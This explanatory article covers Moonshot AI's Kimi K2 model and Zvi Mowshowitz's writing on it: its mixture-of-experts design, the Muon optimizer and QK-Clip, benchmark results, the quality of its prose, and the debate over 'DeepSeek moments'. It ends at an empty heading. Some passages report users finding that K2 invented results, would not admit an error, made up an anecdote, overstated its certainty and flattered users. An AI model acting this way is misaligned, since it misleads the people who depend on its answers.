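# Zvi Mowshowitz on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Chinese open-weight models, July 2025

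## What was Kimi K2, and what did Zvi Mowshowitz write about it?

Kimi K2 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 11 July 2025. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the roughly one trillion numbers that determine its behaviour. On release day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) that it might be the largest open-weight model to date.

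Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers AI in detail in his Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He publishes a long, numbered roundup each week and separate posts on important releases. The 17 July roundup, *AI #125* (Mowshowitz, 2025), has nearly thirty headings, on topics ranging from everyday uses of chatbots to regulation, chip policy and the problem of keeping AI systems under human control. He cares most about that last problem and openly takes a side on it.

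Mowshowitz published *Kimi K2* (2025) within a week of the model's release. In his 17 July roundup, he mentions K2 only briefly, as "excellent", and directs his anger at the US decision to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, which he doesn't discuss in the earlier post. Moonshot's technical report came out after both posts. Nathan Lambert was still waiting for it when he wrote *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* for Interconnects in the days after the launch, and by 21 July readers were discussing the PDF in a Hacker News thread, *Kimi-K2 Tech Report* (2025). Mowshowitz therefore had little to go on beyond Moonshot's launch announcement and other people's experiments.

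### Moonshot in mid-2025

Moonshot was two years old. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon and worked at Meta AI and Google Brain before returning to China. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi* (2025), the company had raised about $1 billion, much less than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Alibaba had become its biggest backer in 2024. Its product was a consumer chatbot, also named Kimi, and its selling point was that it could take dozens of documents at once. Moonshot spent more on advertising in 2024 than any other Chinese AI firm, then cut most of that spending in February 2025 to focus on building models.

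Moonshot had changed its mind about open-sourcing its best model. In February 2024 Yang told Tencent News that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it "would most likely be unreasonable". After K2 came out, the Moonshot engineer Justin Wong said that a closed K2 would have drawn far less attention, and that within a day outside developers had adapted the model to hardware that Moonshot had no staff to support.

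### What Moonshot released, and what it cost

The release contained two models. Kimi-K2-Base has been through only the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and suits people who want to build on it. Kimi-K2-Instruct has had further training for conversation and for using tools such as web search or a command line. Willison measured the files at 958.52 gigabytes, though one developer soon ran a compressed version on two Apple machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

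Moonshot released K2 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, with one added condition. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in the product. For almost all other users, the condition makes no practical difference. Willison calls K2 open weights but not open source because the condition falls outside the accepted definition of an open-source licence.

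K2 was not a reasoning model, meaning it did not write out a long chain of thought before answering. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes it as "a reflex-grade model without long thinking" and promises to add thinking later. Moonshot did use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good results, although some early users took the description to mean it hadn't. Moonshot first used software to generate settings such as food delivery, along with thousands of tools for them. It then ran simulated users and agents through graded tasks and kept the good runs as training data. After that, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, partly on tasks with checkable answers and partly by having the model grade its own work against a rubric.

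People without the hardware to run Kimi K2 could use it through Moonshot for $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Submitting 100,000 tokens of documents, about the length of a short novel, and getting back a 10,000-token report would cost 6 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output, or 8.5 cents in all. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then listed at $3 and $15, so the same job would cost 45 cents, a little over five times as much.

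Price per token can overstate or understate the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Mowshowitz quotes at length Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on Chinese AI, who argued that K2 was probably the cheapest model by far per task for a wide range of work, since it writes no chain of thought and "does not yap". But Moonshot itself listed as a limitation that, on hard reasoning problems, the model could keep generating text until it hit its output limit.

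### A trillion parameters, 32 billion at work

K2 can be so large and still cheap to run because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary dense network, every parameter is used to process every token. In K2, 60 of the 61 layers each contain 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks 8 of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one shared expert that processes every token. The amount of computation depends on how many experts run, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory.

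The technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), states that the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion, or about 3%, are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that K2 most resembles, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, or about 5.5%. K2 is about one and a half times as large but uses slightly less computation per token.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
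|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Dense layers | 3 | 1 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot chose these numbers by experiment. In small trial models, it held the active parameters fixed and added more experts, and the error kept falling. A design that picks 8 experts out of 256, DeepSeek's ratio, needed 1.15 times as much computation to reach the same error as one that picks 8 out of 384. Moonshot cut the number of attention heads, the components that let each token draw on earlier ones, to reduce the computation needed for long documents. Doubling the heads from 64 to 128 would have lowered the error by about 1% at most, while increasing the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token text by 83%.

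Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material. Good text is scarce at that scale, so Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of it in different styles. An early version of K2 trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% when trained once on each of ten rewordings.

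### Muon, and why people doubted it

The less familiar part of K2 is the way Moonshot trained it. Training proceeds in small steps. At each one the software computes a gradient, which shows how every parameter should shift to reduce the model's error, and an optimizer converts the gradient into an actual change. The standard optimizers for large models, Adam and its variant AdamW, adjust the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon, which dates from 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at a time. In simplified form:

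M(t) = μ·M(t−1) + G(t)

O(t) ≈ U·Vᵀ, where M(t) = U·Σ·Vᵀ

W(t) = W(t−1) − η·O(t)

Here G is the gradient, M is a running accumulation of recent gradients, μ (usually 0.95) sets how slowly old gradients fade, W is the matrix of parameters and η is the step size. The second line is Muon's distinctive step. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of independent directions, held in U and V, and a strength for each direction, held in Σ. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to roughly 1. If the accumulated gradient has strength 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a proportional update would move the parameters a hundred times further along the first. Muon moves them about equally far along both, which prevents a few directions from making up most of the update. Computing the exact breakdown at every step would take a lot of computation, so Muon approximates the result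 with five rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration.

Mowshowitz mentions "claims that the method would not scale or would be unstable". Those claims had good grounds, some of which came from Moonshot's own researchers. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as they moved to larger models and more data, because the parameter values kept growing until they exceeded the range that the chips' number format represents precisely. They fixed this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. They also found that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix, so large matrices barely moved, and they added a factor to cancel the effect. With both changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the computation. The largest model they trained this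 way, Moonlight, had 16 billion parameters.

Muon was harder to use on a model with a trillion parameters. AdamW treats each number separately, so a cluster can cut a matrix into pieces and spread them over many chips, whereas Muon needs the whole matrix together. *Dion* (April 2025), a paper proposing a rival method, calculated that Muon would in theory add 0.5% to the computation for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. With existing software it would add much more, because many chips would have to repeat the same work.

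Muon could also make training unstable. Inside each attention head, the model compares tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, queries and keys, to produce scores that determine how much weight one token gives another. In a trial run with a 53-billion-parameter model, plain Muon drove the largest scores past 1,000, a level that often leads to sudden jumps in error and sometimes ruins a run. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks each head after every update. If a head's largest score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the parameters that produce its queries and keys just enough to bring the score back to 100. A score of 400 must fall to a quarter, so in the simplest case QK-Clip halves both sets of parameters. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon, the two earlier repairs and QK-Clip "MuonClip".

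It worked. In K2's run, the largest scores climbed to 100, stayed at the cap for a while, and settled into a normal range after about 30% of the training steps. The error curve has no spikes. So Mowshowitz was right that Moonshot had answered the doubters, at least for a model built like K2. *Dion3* (2026), a later paper in the same line as *Dion*, attributes the success to "a subtle alignment" of circumstances. K2's many small experts keep its matrices small, and Moonshot's way of dividing work among chips happened to suit Muon. Labs with other designs would have had a harder time. Many have tried Muon anyway, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes it as increasingly common in language model training.

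### What the post argues

Mowshowitz opens by concluding that K2 is a good model, especially for an open one that is cheap to run. He calls it "plausibly the best model for creative writing, outright", but says it is not part of the overall frontier, the group of most capable models, and was not meant to be. He says a reasoning version is coming and that readers should "price that in now" so its release does not startle them. (Moonshot released one, Kimi K2 Thinking, that November.) He is referring to January 2025, when a popular app from DeepSeek set off a stock-market scare. He adds that leading in some respects does not mean a laboratory or a country has "caught up".

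Mowshowitz's post mostly compiles other people's evidence, with benchmark results from people who run private tests, usage figures, and dozens of reactions from social media. He adds a sentence or two of judgement between them. Near the end he writes, "It is too early, and I haven't had time with it directly." He usually covers releases this way. The approach is useful because, a few days after a launch, many people trying different tasks will find things that no single reviewer would, and readers can see the original remarks and disagree with his interpretation.

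The user reactions Mowshowitz collected come from a self-selected group. People who post about an obscure Chinese model in its first week mostly like trying new models, and the delighted ones have more reason to post. Mowshowitz gives disappointed users their own heading, but in the first line of the post he still refers to "uniformly high praise", which his own material contradicts. One user he quotes saw K2 invent results instead of running the algorithms it was asked to run. Another could not get it to admit a mathematical error. Teortaxes, an admirer of the model, expected "a certain disenchantment" within days.

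### The "new architecture"

Mowshowitz claims early on that K2 "proves the value of its new architecture", and he closes by wondering what OpenAI or Google might do now that "this architecture has been proven". The early claim is wrong as worded, because K2's architecture is mostly not new. A model's architecture is its structure, including its layers, experts and attention heads, and K2 uses DeepSeek-V3's with a few numbers changed. Mowshowitz partly acknowledges this when he says that K2 takes DeepSeek's design "a bit further".

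In a post that ChinaTalk translated, Moonshot engineer Liu Shaowei wrote that the team had tested many alternatives to DeepSeek V3's architecture before training K2, and none truly beat it. The team was already taking risks with Muon and a much larger model, so they did not want to add untested parts just for novelty. His colleague Su Jianlin said they had copied DeepSeek's attention mechanism partly as a tribute.

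When Mowshowitz asks what would happen if the big American labs "used this as part of a MoE", a mixture of experts, he seems to mean Muon, the optimizer used to train K2. The question is reasonable if it is about Muon, but it would make no sense about K2's architecture, which is already a mixture of experts. An optimizer is used only during training and leaves no separate component in the finished model, so a rival could adopt Muon and keep its own architecture. A smooth training run is evidence that the optimizer is stable, but it doesn't show how much of K2's quality, or of the prose style that people liked, came from Muon and how much from the data and the later training.

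A smaller mistake probably comes from the same haste. Below a quotation about K2's smooth error curve, the post reproduces a "Paper Abstract" on scaling Muon, which readers would naturally assume is K2's. It is the abstract of *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, submitted on 24 February 2025, almost five months before K2 came out. The excerpt doesn't mention QK-Clip, and it stops just before the sentence that introduces Moonlight, the much smaller model the paper is about. It also omits the paper's main result, that Muon is about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW, and instead reads "Muon achieves computational efficiency compared to AdamW".

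## How capable was Kimi K2, and was its writing as good as reported?

Kimi K2 was probably the best open-weight model in July 2025 among those that don't reason before answering. It was strongest at repairing software and using tools. It also came first in three rankings of writing and role-play, but language models judged all three, and human readers disagreed about its prose.

### Moonshot's scores

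For the technical report, Moonshot compared K2 only with models that were not reasoning at length. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking switched off and left out R1-0528, DeepSeek's reasoning model. It also capped most answers at 8,192 tokens. This is a fair way to compare K2 with similar models, but it can't show how K2 compared with the best system available to users.

| Test | What the model has to do | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude Opus 4 |
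|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in Python projects | 65.8 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Tau2-bench | Serve a simulated customer, using software tools | 66.1 | 48.8 | no overall figure |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve recent programming-contest problems | 53.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths for US high-school students | 49.5 | 46.7 | 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 75.1 | 68.4 | 74.9 |

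K2 beat DeepSeek-V3-0324, the March 2025 update of V3, on all five tests, and its lead was widest where the model had to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, K2 scored 65.8% when it could run commands and edit files, and 51.8% when it had to write a single patch without those tools. The tools added 14 points to K2's score but only about 2 to DeepSeek's, which rose from 36.6% to 38.8%.

Tau2-bench shows the same thing. One model handles customer service for a shop, an airline or a phone company, while a second model plays the customer. K2 led DeepSeek by 1.5 points on the shop tasks, 17.5 on the airline tasks and 33.3 on the phone company tasks, where the customer also has tools and the two must fix a fault together. K2's training had included simulated users, so the format was familiar.

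Moonshot overstates two of these results. It says K2 substantially outperformed every rival on Tau2-bench, but K2's simple average across the three domains was 64.3, below Opus 4's 66.3. It also says K2 led all other non-thinking models on GPQA-Diamond by at least five points, but Opus 4 was 0.2 points behind.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 beat K2 on five of the other tests, by at most 2.1 points. The two largest leads were on FRAMES and LongBench v2, which require reasoning over long texts. K2 led by about four points on a third long-text test, which involves finding particular passages.

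K2 did compete with reasoning models on the LMSYS Arena, a public website where a visitor submits a prompt, two randomly chosen anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks a favourite (Willison, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025). The votes produce a ranking like those used in chess. On 17 July, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models, ahead of R1-0528, based on a little over 3,000 votes. This is good evidence that people liked its answers, but visitors often can't check whether an answer is correct, so a confident, well-written mistake can win a vote.

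### Outside tests and users' complaints

The independent results Mowshowitz collected were more mixed. Lech Mazur, who runs his own benchmarks, ranked K2 first for short stories. It did badly on his tests of hallucination, of spotting the theme that links a few examples, and of sorting words into hidden groups. It did worst in his elimination game, in which models form alliances and vote one another out.

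On WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems to be solved in code, K2 did well for a cheap model that doesn't reason. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 kept the highest score of any open model, and xAI's grok-3-mini was cheaper and better than K2. Mowshowitz points out that the test favours reasoning models. K2 was clearly better than DeepSeek's V3-0324 at most things, especially work with tools. It beat R1-0528 on the Arena and in tests of writing and role-play (described below), but lost to it on hard technical problems that benefit from long reasoning.

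Users' reports were consistent with this. One ran K2 for four hours on a job that involved editing many files, with little more than "keep going" every 90 minutes, and thought it by far the best open model for such work. Another compared its writing favourably with every other model's but found it a generation behind on long texts and in some languages other than English. The user who found made-up results in K2's output had asked it to pack squares into a larger square. A reader who commented under the post asked about North Dakota and got the incorrect answer that it borders Nebraska.

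Users disagreed about how sycophantic K2 was. The user with the square-packing problem complained of extreme sycophancy, while another, whose private test K2 had failed, liked that it flattered him less than other models and admitted its mistake when shown. Both may be right, because Moonshot penalised answers that opened with a compliment during training, but a model can stop giving compliments and still agree too readily.

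### How the writing tests work

Sam Paech, who runs a group of tests called EQ-Bench, announced that K2 had taken first place in two of them. One of these, EQ-Bench 3, measures models' emotional intelligence in difficult role-plays, such as a quarrel between partners, so it isn't a writing test in the ordinary sense. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judges the role-plays by comparing two models' responses on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and social skill.

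The other test asks for fiction. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes 32 prompts, each of which a model answers three times, for 96 pieces in all. A Claude judge marks each piece against a list of criteria and also compares pieces from different models. The comparisons yield an Elo rating, from which one can work out how often model A should beat model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

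Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 10-point lead means 51%. Mowshowitz reports that K2 ranked first but was only "edging out" OpenAI's o3, so the two were close to tied. He lists Claude Opus, the original R1 and Claude Sonnet next, with R1-0528 well behind.

Mazur's test required each story to include ten assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. SourcePulse's *writing by lechmazur*, a summary of an earlier version of the test, lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick among the graders. They marked both the story's literary quality and its use of the elements, so a model that was unusually good at fitting in odd requirements had an advantage, though a reader of fiction might not care about that skill.

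AI judges from several companies rated K2's stories highly, and Claude ranked K2 above the Claude models, so a judge's bias toward its own prose can't explain the win. Moonshot found the same preference on Arena-Hard, another AI-judged test, where K2 had a creative writing win rate of 85.0%, compared with 68.5% for Opus 4 and 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

It is much harder to say whether people would agree. On 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the one that human readers preferred 73% of the time, the best result for any general-purpose model. Guessing would give 50%. Surge AI, which asked professional writers to judge stories, found that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with them as little as 43% of the time. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it gives specific examples where the automated judge gave high scores to strings of metaphors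 that the writers found unreadable.

The tests also cover only part of what a regular reader sees. The creative writing test cuts stories to 4,000 characters, around 700 words of English, so the judge may not see the ending. Mazur's graders marked each story separately, so they could miss that a model had used the same image or plot in every one.

### What readers thought of the prose

The critique that Mazur published alongside K2's first place appears to summarize the graders' comments, and it is surprisingly harsh. It praises the stories' structure and inventive metaphors but faults the characters for existing to carry a theme and the endings for being too neat. It also says the stories feel like "artful answers to a prompt" and keep the reader at a distance. Mowshowitz calls these important weaknesses but thinks a model with such faults has already done something remarkable, and he compares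 it to a horse that can talk at all.

Some of his readers were less patient with K2's writing. One found a scene in EQ-Bench's published samples in which a famous actor hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. The bell gives an "apologetic jingle", the actor's sunglasses are "fogged with drizzle and fame", and his voice is "velvet-rough". The reader asked how a bell could apologise and pointed out that velvet isn't rough. Another reader replied that the scene was easy to follow and the objections were pedantic. Both have a point, since the scene makes sense but almost every noun in its opening lines has an ornamental description.

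Surge's professional writers reached a similar verdict in blind comparisons. They thought K2 was competent at business writing but found that its creative attempts "often felt strained", and they singled out the phrase "prognosticative pastry". The comparison included Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released months after K2, so it can't show which model wrote best in July 2025. It does suggest that the overwriting was more than one reader's complaint.

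A user called xl8harder measured K2's vocabulary directly. He took models' answers from SpeechMap, his collection of responses to politically sensitive requests, and reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "ran" and "running" both count as "run". He then averaged two measures of variety:

root TTR = V / √N

Maas index = (log N − log V) / (log N)²

N is the number of words in the answer and V is the number of different words. A 400-word answer that uses 200 different words has a root TTR of 200/√400, or 10. Both formulas adjust for length because longer texts repeat more words. A higher root TTR or a lower Maas index means a more varied vocabulary, and K2 came first on both measures.

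However, the ranking has some odd results, such as the highest-ranked Claude model, Opus 4, coming 67th, although many users, including xl8harder, thought highly of Claude's prose. The sample consists of answers to requests for arguments and opinions and contains little fiction. A count of different words also rewards showy words as much as apt ones, so "prognosticative pastry" would raise K2's score.

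### Why did it sound different?

K2's admirers offered several explanations for its style, including its optimizer, Muon. A user called Doomslide took K2 as confirmation that different optimizers "actually produce different minds". Moonshot does have evidence that Muon affects the resulting model. According to its technical report, Muon spread the strength of each matrix over more directions than Adam did in a 16-billion-parameter trial. But nobody had trained two otherwise identical large models, one with each optimizer, and compared their stories. Several readers also thought K2 sounded like DeepSeek's models, which did not use Muon. If they were right, Muon can't be necessary for the style.

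Mowshowitz guessed that K2's writing came less from the data Moonshot used than from data it left out or training it didn't do. Many models learn to chat partly from other chatbots' answers and pick up their habits. Moonshot says it generated the example answers for K2's training with its earlier model, K1.5, and specialised in-house models, then used human or AI judges to filter them. This supports Mowshowitz's guess but doesn't prove it, because K2 also learned from the web, where text written by other chatbots is common. One user suspected heavy training on o3's output, because K2 had similar quirks.

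Others credited the Chinese language. A user called Difficult Yang described K2's prose as "very Chinese English" and compared it to reading xianxia, a genre of Chinese fantasy, in translation for the first time. Another user, who had read a xianxia novel in Vietnamese and partly in English, had noticed the same resemblance. But when xl8harder asked whether bilingual training was the cause, Yang said the simplest explanation was reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that he didn't really know. Bilingual training also can't explain why R1 and R1-0528, from the same Chinese company, scored so differently on writing.

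That difference suggests that the later stages of training matter, and Moonshot's approach to them was unusual. For tasks with no correct answer, such as stories, K2 wrote several responses and then, acting as a critic, compared them in pairs. Training then made the better-ranked responses more likely. The critic's general instructions favoured brief, natural and direct answers and forbade the model to explain why its own response was good. Moonshot staff added criteria for particular kinds of request. Moonshot also penalised answers over a length limit and, early in training, made K2 choose its words more randomly so that it would try more styles.

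The process accounts well for K2's brevity and lack of flattery. It explains the lavish metaphors less clearly, since the general instructions don't ask for any. It may also help explain the high scores. A model trained to score well with an AI critic could also score well with other AI judges, if they too favour conspicuous literary effects. Surge's examples suggest this, but testing it would require a version of K2 trained without the critic.

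### "Time to slop"

The last explanation is that K2 was simply new. Slop is generic machine prose that readers recognise by its repeated patterns. Mowshowitz suggests that every writer or model has a "time to slop", which is how much a reader can take in before the patterns become obvious. American models sound alike, so reading one makes a reader notice the patterns in the others sooner. Readers take longer to notice the patterns of a model that sounds different, even if it repeats them just as often. Yang had made much the same point about xianxia, which seems fresh until the second or third book.

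Mowshowitz leans towards the view that K2 is "fundamentally" less slop-like, but he guesses that much of its appeal comes from being different. The vocabulary measure supports his view that K2's writing is different, because it describes the text and doesn't depend on how bored the reader is. The AI judges' scores don't depend on boredom either, because they assess each pair of stories with no memory of the thousands they have already marked. For the same reason, they can't measure time to slop, which depends on how one person responds to reading a lot of K2.

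If the idea is right, people who had already read a lot of DeepSeek's prose should tire of K2 sooner. At least one reader of the newsletter dismissed its stories within days as "overcooked edgy r1-sounding stuff". A proper test would give the same people K2's stories over several weeks and record when their ratings fell. Without such a test, the evidence can show that K2's style was distinctive, but not how much the optimizer, the data, the languages and the critic each contributed, because Moonshot released a single model that combined them all.

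### Vivid detail and invented facts

John Pressman, another of the users Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that K2 names specific people and places where other models stay vague. He thought its writing had the rich detail of histories and memoirs. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where Mowshowitz also posts, agreed. The commenter found K2's writing engaging because it seemed to pack in as many facts as possible, but said the model made facts up when it reached the limits of its knowledge.

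Inventing details such as street names is a normal part of writing fiction, but in a factual answer it produces errors that look like expertise. One user saw K2 tell Claude a specific, plausible and apparently invented anecdote about a Chinese student who had once asked it to justify the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

Moonshot's accuracy tests mostly don't measure this problem. K2 scored 98.9 out of 100 on a test of whether summaries stay true to their source, and 88.5 on one that checks answers against a supplied document, where DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 68.3. Both tests give the model the facts it needs. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions with no text to consult, K2 answered only 31.0% correctly, though this was better than Opus 4's 22.8% and shows that K2 knew a lot of obscure facts.

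Kimi K2's training may also have made the errors harder to spot. Moonshot's critic model marked down phrases such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that K2 may overstate its certainty as a result.

### The writing of later Kimi models

Some admirers of Kimi K2 still liked K2 Thinking, the reasoning version. One wrote that Kimi was still remarkably good at writing and that, unlike other models, it had not become a worse writer when it reasoned first. The developer of a companion app, who needed a model to write well from thousands of words of background, found it terrible. A third user liked its explanations of mathematics but said that its eloquence made its errors harder to spot than GPT-5's.

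Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In *Kimi K2.5*, Mowshowitz notes that the model ranked well for long-form fiction, but several users he quotes thought it had lost its character. Without instructions about its identity, it sometimes called itself Claude, and they concluded that Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers. One called its personality a clear regression from the July 2025 model. Another, who had said in July that K2 might be his new favourite, said K2's main appeal had been answers unlike any other model's, which often meant better writing but worse tool use.

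Evaluations of individual stories were more favorable. One of Surge AI's writers found a K2.5 story confusing at first, then "quite creative and original", and preferred it to a predictable competing story. By then, Mazur had replaced his marks out of ten with direct comparisons between stories, still judged by language models. In his April 2026 ranking, K2.5 came eighth of 23, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral but well ahead of DeepSeek's V3.2.

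Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The developer who posts as art reports in *Kimi K3 broke 90%!* (2026) that it was the first open-weight model to score above 90% on ErrataBench, a test of finding and correcting mistakes in long English texts. The test comes from a company that makes writing software, and it measures proofreading, which K3 could do well without being able to write a good story.

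## Was Kimi K2 another DeepSeek moment, or had such releases become routine?

Kimi K2 was not another DeepSeek moment. It impressed people who follow AI closely but caused no stock-market scare. Over the next year, strong Chinese open-weight models did become routine, in that they came out every couple of months and were about as good as the trend suggested. Public reaction did not become routine, though. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, tech shares fell and one publication ran a headline declaring America's lead gone.

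### The panic of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, along with a free app that quickly became popular. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the resulting fall in US tech stocks at $1 trillion. Five months after the release, Mowshowitz argued in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that R1 was impressive but not very surprising, and that the shock came from several circumstances that happened to coincide. He still thought so in July 2026, when he reprinted his full list of those circumstances in *On Kimi K3*.

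One of these was a misread number. News spread that DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, for about $6 million. People compared that figure, which covered only the computing for V3's training, with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz likens this to saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food. DeepSeek did spend less on a like-for-like basis, but by a much smaller margin.

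The app also made R1 look better than it was. It was free and well designed, and it showed the model's chain of thought, which most users had never seen before. DeepSeek was following other labs, so it had little reason to hide R1's reasoning from imitators. The timing helped too, because R1 came out just before a run of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear the US labs were still ahead. DeepSeek had also released R1 as fast as it could, despite faults listed in its own paper, and this speed made the company look closer to the frontier than it was.

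Mowshowitz thinks investors misunderstood even the good news about R1. Anyone who wanted to run it had to buy or rent chips, often Nvidia's, so a cheap and capable model could increase demand for them.

DeepSeek's next release was a rough test of this account. R1-0528, the May 2025 update, scored 66% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier, up from the original R1's 53%, yet hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Mowshowitz searched the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* and found no articles about it. Nvidia's shares rose 4%, which the writer Gwern took as refuting the idea that R1 alone had caused the January crash. The share price is weak evidence, since Nvidia published its quarterly results the day R1-0528 came out. The lack of attention is better evidence that R1's quality can't fully explain the panic, although people who already knew from January that DeepSeek was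 good had less reason to react in May.

### Two readings of K2 in the same week

Mowshowitz reminded readers that they had underreacted to V3 in December 2024 and then overreacted to R1, which DeepSeek built on top of it. He therefore advised them to adjust their expectations, and "if desired your stock portfolio", in advance for K2's reasoning version. He also told them not to say that China had caught up, and to stay calm if Moonshot released an app and it became popular for a while.

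Nathan Lambert, who was building open models at the research institute Ai2, wanted his readers to be more worried. In an essay the same week, he called R1 "more of a prequel than a one-off fluke". He concluded from K2 that DeepSeek was far from the only Chinese company that could build such a model, that China was approaching or had reached the frontier, and that the West was falling further behind in open models.

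His case for the third was strong. The best American open model he could name was "maybe" Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team had all released clearly more useful models with more permissive licences. Tencent, MiniMax and Z.ai were only slightly behind them. Lambert thought this would matter commercially, because new products were using far more tokens, and a company can shop around among hosts for an open model instead of paying the high margins on a closed one. He described the situation as "what losing looks like" until open research in the US and Europe got the funding he wanted for it.

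Lambert nevertheless expected K2's effect to build slowly. R1 had been the first model to show ordinary users its reasoning, while K2 was not a reasoning model. People had also learned that a final training run is cheap once a lab has the expertise, so a low training cost for K2 would surprise fewer of them.

Lambert and Mowshowitz both thought K2 was an excellent open model, expected more like it, and attributed R1's fame partly to its visible reasoning and its price. But they used "DeepSeek moment" differently. Lambert meant evidence that should change people's expectations, while Mowshowitz meant a public overreaction to such evidence, so K2 could easily be a DeepSeek moment in Lambert's sense but not in Mowshowitz's.

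They did disagree about whether K2 had reached the frontier. Mowshowitz said it had not, and he was right. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and every model with the top score since 2023 has been American.

Lambert was right that DeepSeek was no exception. On 25 July, two weeks after K2, Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 followed around the end of the month. Sixteen months later, Gul listed more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own model families. They include Xiaomi, which makes over a hundred products, and the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in June 2026.

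### Why no Western company had built it

According to the commentator Teortaxes, Moonshot had about 200 people, few of whom had worked at a leading lab, and a modest chip budget. He thought dozens of Western companies could in theory have made K2. He considered it significant that none had, though he wasn't sure what to conclude from that.

Mowshowitz argued that American companies had little reason to release cheap open models. In China, doing so was one of the best options for an AI company. It brought national prestige, the government encouraged it, and the company could publish the model with a basic implementation and leave the features to others. An American team with the same skills could get a higher valuation by doing something else. A cheap open model usually made almost no profit, a top lab could overtake it at any time, and the best engineers would get better offers elsewhere.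 He added that Chinese labs had to be inventive because they were short of chips, while American labs could use more chips instead.

The first test of Mowshowitz's explanation came on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI scores that model at 139.6 and Alibaba's July model at 145.3, although Epoch estimates that the two took about the same computation to train. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without open weights, scored 150. This fits Mowshowitz's explanation, because the model OpenAI gave away scored well below the one it was selling.

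Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, provides a more direct test of whether a young American company would build a leading open model. It released its first model, Inkling, in mid-2026. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert calls Inkling strong but not at K3's level. So incentives didn't stop American companies from releasing open models, but a year after K2 none had matched the best Chinese one.

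But incentives can't be the whole explanation. In July 2026, Lambert ranked Moonshot third among labs, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and Mowshowitz also put K3 ahead of both companies on Epoch's index. Meta and Google had enormous budgets and strong incentives to build the best model they could. If Moonshot could pass them, it must have been unusually good at building models, which is closer to Lambert's view.

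The prestige part of the explanation is also doubtful. Lambert, who has visited Chinese labs, thinks they opened their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. He knew of no senior Chinese leader who had publicly backed open-source AI before Xi Jinping did so in the week of K3's release. Mowshowitz himself later gave a more commercial explanation, writing that Alibaba had tried keeping its largest models closed and gave up because they weren't good enough to compete with American models for paying customers.

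### From K2 Thinking to K3

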